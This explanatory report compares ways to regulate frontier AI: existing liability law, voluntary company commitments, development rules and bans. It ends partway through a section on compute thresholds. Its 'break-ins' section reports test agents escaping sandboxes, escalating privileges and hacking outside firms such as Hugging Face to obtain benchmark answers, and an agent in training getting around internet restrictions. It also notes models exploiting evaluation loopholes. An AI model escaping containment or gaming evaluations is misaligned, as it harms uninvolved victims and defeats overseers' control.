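# Options for regulating advanced AI: no new rules, rules on development, a ban, or international standards

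## What is being regulated, and the four routes

Regulation of advanced AI covers the laws, official powers and technical standards with which governments control, or could control, how companies build and use the most capable AI systems. Governments have four main routes. They can add no new rules and rely on existing law and companies' promises. They can set development rules, which are binding duties on developers before and during training, during internal use and at release. They can forbid some kinds of development, either with no planned end (a ban) or until a set date or until a condition is met (a pause). Or they can take standards that experts draft in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and apply them from a system's design to its retirement.

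Regulating advanced AI was a fringe subject until recently. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed researchers' proposals for addressing the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

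### What the rules would cover

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as summarising text, generating images or writing code. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so it stops being one when better models arrive, even if it has not changed. Models are also distinct from the systems built on them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI assembled from several models, a chat interface, filters and web access. The distinction matters in law because one company may train a model and another may sell a chatbot built on it.

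The term "artificial intelligence" is too broad for rules meant to cover only advanced AI. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, defines AI to include any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task, which would cover a spam filter. Legislators who want to regulate only frontier models need a threshold, a measured value above which a rule applies. The most common candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Congress Docket, a website with unofficial summaries of US bills, the Senate bill S. 2938 defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have probably passed that figure already, and they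 estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold each year.

Superintelligence is harder to define. The word ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an older definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it much more broadly, as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or which someone could easily modify to that point. Under this bill, a system as good as a competent professional in many fields might be illegal, though it would not be superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs at other tasks.

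One measure of how close existing systems are to any of this is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. An agent is a model with tools and memory that let it pursue a goal with little supervision. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put this task length at just over two hours. By May the evaluation organisation METR, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", put it at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours. On the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems. Anthropic (September 2026),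 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. According to METR (August 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation in July. Bengio and colleagues had listed independent multi-day projects among the things that general-purpose AI could not do. Sixteen hours of skilled work is two working days, so that item now looks out of date. Other items on their list, such as useful household work by robots, concern abilities these tests do not measure.

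### The lifecycle, and where each route acts

A rule has to apply to something a developer does, at a point when someone else can check it. An AI system's lifecycle has six such points.

Advanced AI development starts with chips and data centres. Bengio and colleagues say first-stage training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few firms can supply them. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *Advanced AI governance* names one producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips (ASML, in the Netherlands) and three advanced manufacturers (TSMC, Intel and Samsung). Governments can count chips, control exports and inspect data centres. A ban or a pause depends on these controls more than the other routes do, because a forbidden training run would still need a physical site and a great deal of hardware.

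In the next stage, training proper, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so any rule that acts at this stage must rely on a proxy, such as the training compute the developer plans to use. Bans and pauses apply here, as do the more demanding development rules. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts risk assessments before frontier training runs first in its programme for domestic regulation.

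Further training, or post-training, refines the base model. The developer trains it on specialised data, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and tests it between rounds until the results are satisfactory. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing power at the time of use. A permit granted before the first training run therefore covers less of what determines a model's capabilities than it once would have. Someone other than the original developer can also do this work. In distillation, a team trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities fit this stage because there is now a model to test.

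Early debates about AI law mostly overlooked internal use, in which a company runs a finished model for its own purposes before selling it, or without ever selling it. One of those purposes is building the next model. When AI systems take over more and more of that work from people, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A law that applies only once a product reaches customers covers none of this. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems at this stage. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts more emphasis than the draft did on policies that also generate evidence about internal deployments. Development rules can cover internal use if legislators write them that way, and a ban on building a system covers it by definition.

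A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer can switch off access to its servers but cannot recall downloaded weights, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that after an open release neither companies nor governments can do much to control the effects. All four routes can apply at release. Existing law starts to apply at roughly this stage, because the model now affects customers and the public.

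After release, the developer watches how people use the system, fixes faults and often trains the model further, until it retires the system. Courts and existing agencies mostly act at this stage, after someone has suffered harm. Development rules can also require incident reports. International standards are the only route designed to cover the whole lifecycle, but they are voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes them binding.

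| Route | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new regulation | Harm, breach of existing law, or a company's own promise | Obey general law; keep voluntary commitments | Courts and existing agencies; for promises, mostly the company itself |
| Development rules | A threshold, such as training compute, revenue or capability | Assess risks, secure the model, disclose, admit auditors; in an approval regime, wait for permission | A regulator, or a body it licenses |
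| Ban or pause | A system or training run that meets the legal definition | Do not build it, or stop until the condition is met | A national agency and the criminal courts; across borders, inspectors under a treaty |
| International standards | Adoption by a company, or a law, contract or treaty that refers to the standard | Follow the documented process at each stage | Certifiers and customers; a regulator where law makes the standard binding |

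### Why governments consider regulating at all

Much of the danger from frontier models falls on people who never bought anything, whereas a faulty word processor harms its buyer and loses its maker a customer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no general legal duty to do this, which is a point in favor of voluntary action. But the potential victims had no say in whether the safeguards were good enough, and no contract with a company that might later decide to skip them.

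Outsiders also have limited knowledge of how developers train, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it leaves governments unable to judge whether a safety claim is true. The usual remedy is a right to inspect, but the developer may not know whether the claim is true either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) identified three problems that frontier models pose for regulators: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, it is difficult to prevent deployed models from causing harm, and models spread quickly. Since then, Bengio and colleagues report, models have more often distinguished test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Disclosure shares what the company has found but does not improve its tests.

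Competition makes both problems worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay the economist James Miller's argument that the more developers there are, the more risk each will accept, because each expects that if it holds back, another will take the risk first. A cautious company then loses ground without making the public any safer. A rule removes that disadvantage only among the companies it binds, so the argument for one is strong within a single country but weaker when competitors are abroad.

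### How regulation itself fails

A regulator might not do better. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center points out that most knowledge of the technology is in the private sector, so governments often lack the expertise to design a regime, let alone enforce one. To get that expertise, they must hire from the industry or consult it. Lobbying also gives outside interests influence over regulators, though those interests don't always want weaker rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected established interests on both sides, some with money to gain from faster AGI development and some from slower. The Institute for Law & AI lists corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic as a precedent for regulatory capture.

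Slowness is the best documented of the failures. During the Cold War, the United States controlled exports of high-performance computers but struggled to update the limits as fast as the hardware improved. States spent nearly twenty years after 2004 negotiating a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. Training compute, by comparison, grows fivefold each year.

A government cannot be sure of avoiding these failures by waiting until it knows more. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work and late action can leave society exposed. The Institute's review gives examples of premature legal attention to weather modification, deep-seabed mining and self-driving cars, which all took far longer to arrive than lawyers expected. It also cites a study of nearly 100 environmental disputes in which fear of a false alarm often stalled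 action, although false alarms were rare and the evidence of possible harm was sufficient. That study is more systematic evidence than the three examples and favours acting earlier, but it applies only partly to AI. Most environmental rules restrict one substance or practice, whereas a mistaken rule on frontier models could delay uses in medicine, science and education at once.

### Five criteria for comparing the routes

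The case for regulating and the record of failed regulation suggest five questions to ask about any route. The first is how much risk it removes, since even a strict rule can remove little. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, says that overly strict and broad rules in the United Kingdom might deny people there the technology's benefits while hardly reducing global risk, and that doing nothing would leave the country few tools to defend its people.

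That example also illustrates the next criterion, the benefits that a route delays or loses. A new medicine that arrives two years late is too late for some patients but can still help others, while a line of research that a ban stops may never resume.

A third criterion is whether anyone can detect a breach. Several writers cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that cutting-edge research tends to require investments that outsiders might notice. Developments since then have mostly supported their point, at least for the first developer to reach a capability, who needs tens of thousands of chips. Secrecy is easier for developers who copy an existing capability, because distillation lets them do so with fewer chips.

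The next consideration is political feasibility, which changes over time. In the mid-2000s, campaigners failed to get autonomous weapons onto the disarmament agenda because others found the issue too speculative. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, had early support at the highest level but failed.

The last criterion is how easily a government can correct the choice if it turns out to be wrong. On paper, it can lift a pause or amend a threshold. In practice, rules gain defenders, which makes them harder to change. The Institute's review cites the contrast between American and European rules on genetically modified crops as a case of path dependence. Inaction can also be irreversible, since model weights can't be recalled once they are published. This criterion matters more than usual here because everyone is choosing under so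 much uncertainty.

### Combinations, and other ways to divide the options

Policies rarely follow only one route. The Sanders–Casar bill bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development until a new federal agency has clear rules and review processes in place. It also has the agency monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and directs the government to seek international agreements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate their models and report incidents, among other duties, and leaves European standards organisations to write supporting technical standards. Companies' voluntary promises can also become law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes aligning British rules with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an existing set of such promises.

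Earlier surveys divide the options differently. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center places countries on a scale from laissez-faire to command-and-control. As of September 2024, the United States was near the laissez-faire end, China was at the other, and the European Union was in between with "co-regulation", in which officials and companies adjust the rules in dialogue. The scale describes a government's style more than the content of its rules. The Institute for Law & AI asks who could shape advanced AI, what tools each of them has, and how others might persuade them to use those tools. Its unranked list of proposals includes using existing law, pauses, licensing, controls on chips and new international bodies. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals for society into doing nothing, integrating AGI into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities to keep pace, and giving up AGI research.

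Some proposals fall outside the four routes. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted the government to fund research into safe AGI and leave AGI development unregulated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to develop frontier AI together. A government could combine public funding or a public project with any of the four routes, but it would still have to decide what private developers may do.

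## No new regulation: existing law, liability and voluntary promises

If a government passes no law on AI, developers are still subject to existing law on negligence, product liability and contracts, and to the rules of any industry that uses their models. Insurers may also set conditions, and companies make voluntary promises. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the main additions by April 2026 were transparency laws in California and New York. That month, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) still described frontier development in the country as "almost entirely unregulated".

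### What existing law covers

Negligence has the widest reach, because it protects strangers as well as customers. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss (B < P × L). Judges rarely do this calculation, but the principle is that a developer should spend on safety as long as the spending prevents more harm than it costs.

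In principle, a product liability claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. For a faulty design, though, many American courts also want proof of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. Those courts have not settled whether software is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does cover software, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under it.

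Contracts bind only the parties to them, and business software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes, often at about a year's fees. Because insurers pay claims, they can demand safeguards, charge careless firms more, or refuse cover. This works as a kind of private regulation where insurers have enough past claims to price a risk, but they have very few for frontier models.

Some AI already falls under the regulators of particular industries. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, a free-market paper that predates the current generation of models, calls AI "born captive" if its field already has a regulator and "born free" if it doesn't. A diagnostic tool is born captive because medical-device regulators already cover it. A general-purpose model belongs to no industry, so sector regulators mostly reach it through its users and its possible victims. For example, PYMNTS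 reported in autumn 2026 that the European Central Bank had given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. This requirement does not apply to the developer of a model used in such an attack.

### From a break-in to a damages claim

Suppose a market-research firm rents an AI agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on another company's frontier model. The firm tells the agent to collect hospital prices. One hospital's server rejects the request, so the agent exploits a software flaw to break in and corrupts the scheduling system while copying data. The hospital spends $5 million on repairs and cancels a week of operations, and a patient dies while waiting for surgery.

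The hospital first has to find out who was behind the intrusion. Its engineers can see little more than an intruder working from a rented server. A claim can fail at this stage because some victims never notice the attack, as PYMNTS reported of some organisations that AI models broke into or targeted in the summer of 2026. In this case, a court orders the server's owner to name its customer, which leads the hospital to the research firm.

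The hospital now has three possible defendants and no contract with any of them. The research firm gave an innocent instruction, and neither it nor the vendor has much money, so the hospital's lawyers want to include the developer of the underlying model in the case. A prosecutor probably can't help them, because the main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without permission, and nobody here intended that.

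The hospital sues the developer for negligence. The developer replies that it owed no duty to a hospital connected to it only through a chain of two contracts. Courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, and whether corrupted data count as damaged property is open to argument. The patient's family has a stronger claim on this point because courts do award damages for a death, but it would have more difficulty proving that the delay caused the death.

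Next the hospital must show what a careful developer would have done, such as testing the model for unprompted break-ins or blocking it from attacking servers. No statute sets the standard, so each side hires experts who base their arguments on what other developers do, and the companies' published safety policies become evidence. If no developer tests for break-ins, the hospital has to persuade the court that the whole industry is careless, an argument courts have sometimes accepted in other industries.

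Finally, the court must decide whether the break-in would have happened if the developer had taken the precaution. The vendor's instructions to the model, the research firm's request and the hospital's own unpatched software all contributed, and the court may divide the damages among those responsible. To show what caused the break-in, the hospital needs the agent's logs, which the defendants hold. The court can order them to hand over any logs they kept. Some years later, the hospital collects part of its $5 million, most likely in a settlement paid by the developer's insurer.

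That is a tolerable result for an accident of this size. The victim gets some money, the developer has a reason to add the safeguard, and legislators didn't have to guess in advance which safeguard to require.

### Where liability runs out

Small changes to the facts can defeat the claim. If the model's weights are free to download, the user may have run the agent on a private machine, kept no logs and disappeared. If a model helps a novice make a pathogen, the victims' families must prove that the novice could not have made it with textbooks and a search engine. The developer can also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime, not the model, caused the deaths.

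A developer can also cause more damage than it can pay for. Say a precaution costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so by Hand's test the developer is careless to skip it. But a developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only 0.1% of $100 billion to its shareholders. That is $100 million, a fifth of what the precaution costs. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the possible disaster grows relative to the company, so liability gives the weakest incentive against the largest harms.

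Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only as far as insurers will sell cover. In the United States, private insurers would not cover the worst case for nuclear reactors, and Congress had to pass a new statute, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It required operators to carry the insurance they could get, capped their liability beyond that and promised public money.

Money can't make up for some harms, such as deaths, and if an AI system took control away from people, there would be no court to sue in. The law has to prevent such harms. Judges can issue injunctions to stop a threatened harm, but a claimant would need strong evidence that the harm was imminent, and the company holds that evidence.

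So existing law handles moderate, traceable accidents fairly well and catastrophes badly. Supporters of this route can accept this and still oppose new rules, believing that the rules would do more harm than leaving the gap open.

### The case for holding back

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants regulators to show that a serious, systemic problem exists before they look for a solution, and to compare several solutions before they pick one. It calls the alternative "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it takes from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Officials know less about frontier models than developers do, and developers have their own reasons to fix faults, because faults drive customers away. On this view, market pressure works faster and targets problems more precisely than regulation.

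An early rule can also lock in the wrong practice. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required manufacturers of digital recorders to build in copying controls and pay royalties. Personal computers soon made most of the act obsolete. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight.

Compliance costs may favour the largest firms, which can afford the lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in November 2026 that regulating frontier developers would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. How much this matters depends on the rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have had about five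 companies each send one email every few months. That burden is too small to protect incumbents, but a licence that takes a year and a legal department to obtain could keep smaller firms out.

The strongest argument against new regulation is that people would lose benefits if it delayed AI. Winter and Bullock do not themselves favour leaving AI to the market, but they use the history of nuclear power to explain why others do. Barriers to cheap nuclear energy, they write, have likely caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that reactors would have avoided. Regulators tend to underrate the victims of premature rules because nobody recognises them as victims. If AI speeds up medicine, such rules could cause deaths on a larger scale. Winter and Bullock also point out that a richer society with more intelligence at its disposal may be better at averting disasters, including ones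 unrelated to AI, which is another reason for restraint in regulating it.

These arguments are strong against detailed rules for a technology with ordinary dangers. But Winter and Bullock point out that the nuclear age also produced nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone wants a free market in those. They think the case for leaving AI to the market usually rests on an unstated assumption that AI will not become very powerful. That seems right, and the disagreement depends mainly on this assumption. Someone who expects AI to remain a productivity tool should worry mostly about bad rules. But the argument from lost medical progress assumes very capable AI, so anyone who relies on it has to take the dangers of such AI seriously too.

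### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's own proposal is a borderline case of this option. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on building the capacity to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions. First, AI with an impact like that of the agricultural or industrial revolution might arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it. Third, a technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments that wait for proof will start too late.

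The measures mostly concern information and staff. Developers would publish safety policies, privately report more sensitive details to a government agency, and later let in auditors. Employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Agencies would test models, share results with allies, help companies protect their model weights from theft, and hire far more experts. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had a federal rule to replace them.

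"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock say the stakes are so high that a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. They accept this risk of waste only for public money and are wary of any burden on innovation. This difference needs defending, because the same stakes could also justify slowing the technology down. They argue that the possible benefits are as large as the possible harms, so slowing down would put huge benefits at risk.

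They also answer the worry that regulators with new powers will find excuses to use them. They argue that reporting duties and better salaries are less open to abuse than emergency powers, which they deliberately left out. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

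This is sensible, but a better-informed agency could find a model that it thinks nobody should be running and, despite having the facts and the staff, lack the authority to stop it. Congress may not grant that authority quickly. Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Their partial answer is the conditional rule, which a legislature passes now but which takes effect only if some trigger occurs. That would help a great deal, but legislators would still have to agree today on the trigger and the consequence, which is the hard part of regulating.

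### Promises before the summer of 2026

Until someone has that authority, the public depends on what companies promise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute praised an early example, OpenAI's pledge to put 20% of its computing power into alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to behave as people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the team.

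Fifteen leading companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Several developers also published if-then safety policies, which say that if a model shows a given dangerous capability, the company will apply given safeguards before going further. The most demanding of these promises was Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which the company dropped when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

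The reasoning behind that change has some logic, since a careful company that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead. But it means the promise lapsed in a close race, which is when people would want it to hold. No law prevented the change. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, but openly withdrawing a promise is not deception.

The US government's testing of models before release is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests the most advanced American and foreign models and is the industry's main contact for such work, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In spring 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on AI. According to a blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order provided for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a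 public release, and classified tests of hacking ability, which the National Security Agency would design. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, reportedly warned the President about the voluntary review.

President Trump issued an order, but by 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that it should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the government's new process with the companies were still confidential in August. Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the tests are any good. A review before release also does not protect anyone from what a model does inside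 the company beforehand.

### The break-ins

That gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, then gained further privileges until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the benchmark's solutions, and broke into it.

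METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal answers. Either way, hundreds of agents cooperated to pursue a narrow goal through someone else's computers.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Similar disclosures followed:

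- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. One of its models had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests".
- Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model onto the internet, and the news came out on 5 August.
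- Google said on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. In one case the model had guessed passwords, and in two it had found credentials in a public repository.

Three victims in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but the companies do a great many runs, and four competitors made much the same mistake of connecting a model trained to hack to a network they wrongly believed was closed. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, which is a good example of voluntary action. Google disclosed its break-ins four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them, KTVU reports. Victims who haven't noticed a break-in cannot sue, so liability here depended on companies disclosing the break-ins they could be sued for.

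### The White House Accord

The government responded mainly with another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company commits to internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including controls to keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

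The Accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, PYMNTS noted. It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who checks it and how. None of the four layers specifies a result that would require a company to stop training. Trump seemed content with that, telling reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

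*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, called the Accord in many ways a positive step that left questions open. This praise has some merit, because the Accord covers training as well as release and so reaches further than a pre-release review. It may also unintentionally strengthen liability, since a company whose own auditor has warned its board in writing will struggle to argue later that it took reasonable care. The company's lawyers may foresee this and prefer lenient auditors.

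### Stopping on their own terms

Besides signing commitments, companies stopped work they wanted to do several times in 2026. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) describes the company's first pauses, which involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) also reports pauses at that company. OpenAI later called a larger halt after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026).

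| When | Company | What it stopped | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks later |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks later, for the training environments |
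| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | First-stage training of its next model | January 2027 or later |

Anthropic's November delay is the best documented of the voluntary delays. The company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000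 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also began a trial rule under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. Research continued on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

Amodei called the six-week wait substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI, METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the company gave up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have in three months a year earlier. Google did not wait, and had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

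In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, cites his claim that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Tech Trenches is still unimpressed by the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, including two released ten days before its stock-market debut on 19 November. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy.

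The blog post concedes that Anthropic had told investors in an October filing that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives outsiders some reason to believe that the delay happened, but no say in how long it lasts.

The companies do pause, sometimes to their own disadvantage, so the most cynical view of them is wrong. But each company chose when to pause, for how long and what test to meet before resuming, and no outsider could have forced any of those decisions. Formal promises also turned out to be a poor guide to what companies do. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed its next model even though Amodei described the race as close. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes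 does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. That record is decent for a company, but it is an unreliable basis for public safety.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, judges Anthropic more harshly. In a post on X that Common Dreams (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the company had to be judged on its actions, and that the only federal bill it had supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. His complaint is about lobbying, not the delay, but it bears on how far anyone should rely on goodwill.

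Many people inside the companies doubt that goodwill is enough. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might grow faster than the ability to control them, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a pause.

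The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be very difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that even a well-run slowdown within one country would be far too short. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If he is right, a six-week delay helps very little. If the necessary work takes months, as Amodei seems to hope, voluntary delays could cover a useful share of it, provided competitors also wait. Amodei does not count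 on competitors waiting, and he also asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay.

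## Deciding which AI systems a rule covers

Any law of the kind Amodei asked for must define which models or companies it covers, as must bans, approval regimes and disclosure laws in general. A definition that is too broad forces university labs to hire compliance lawyers, while one that is too narrow or out of date may leave out the most dangerous model of the year. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, company size or measured capability. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

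### The compute test

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, usually words or parts of words. To predict one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

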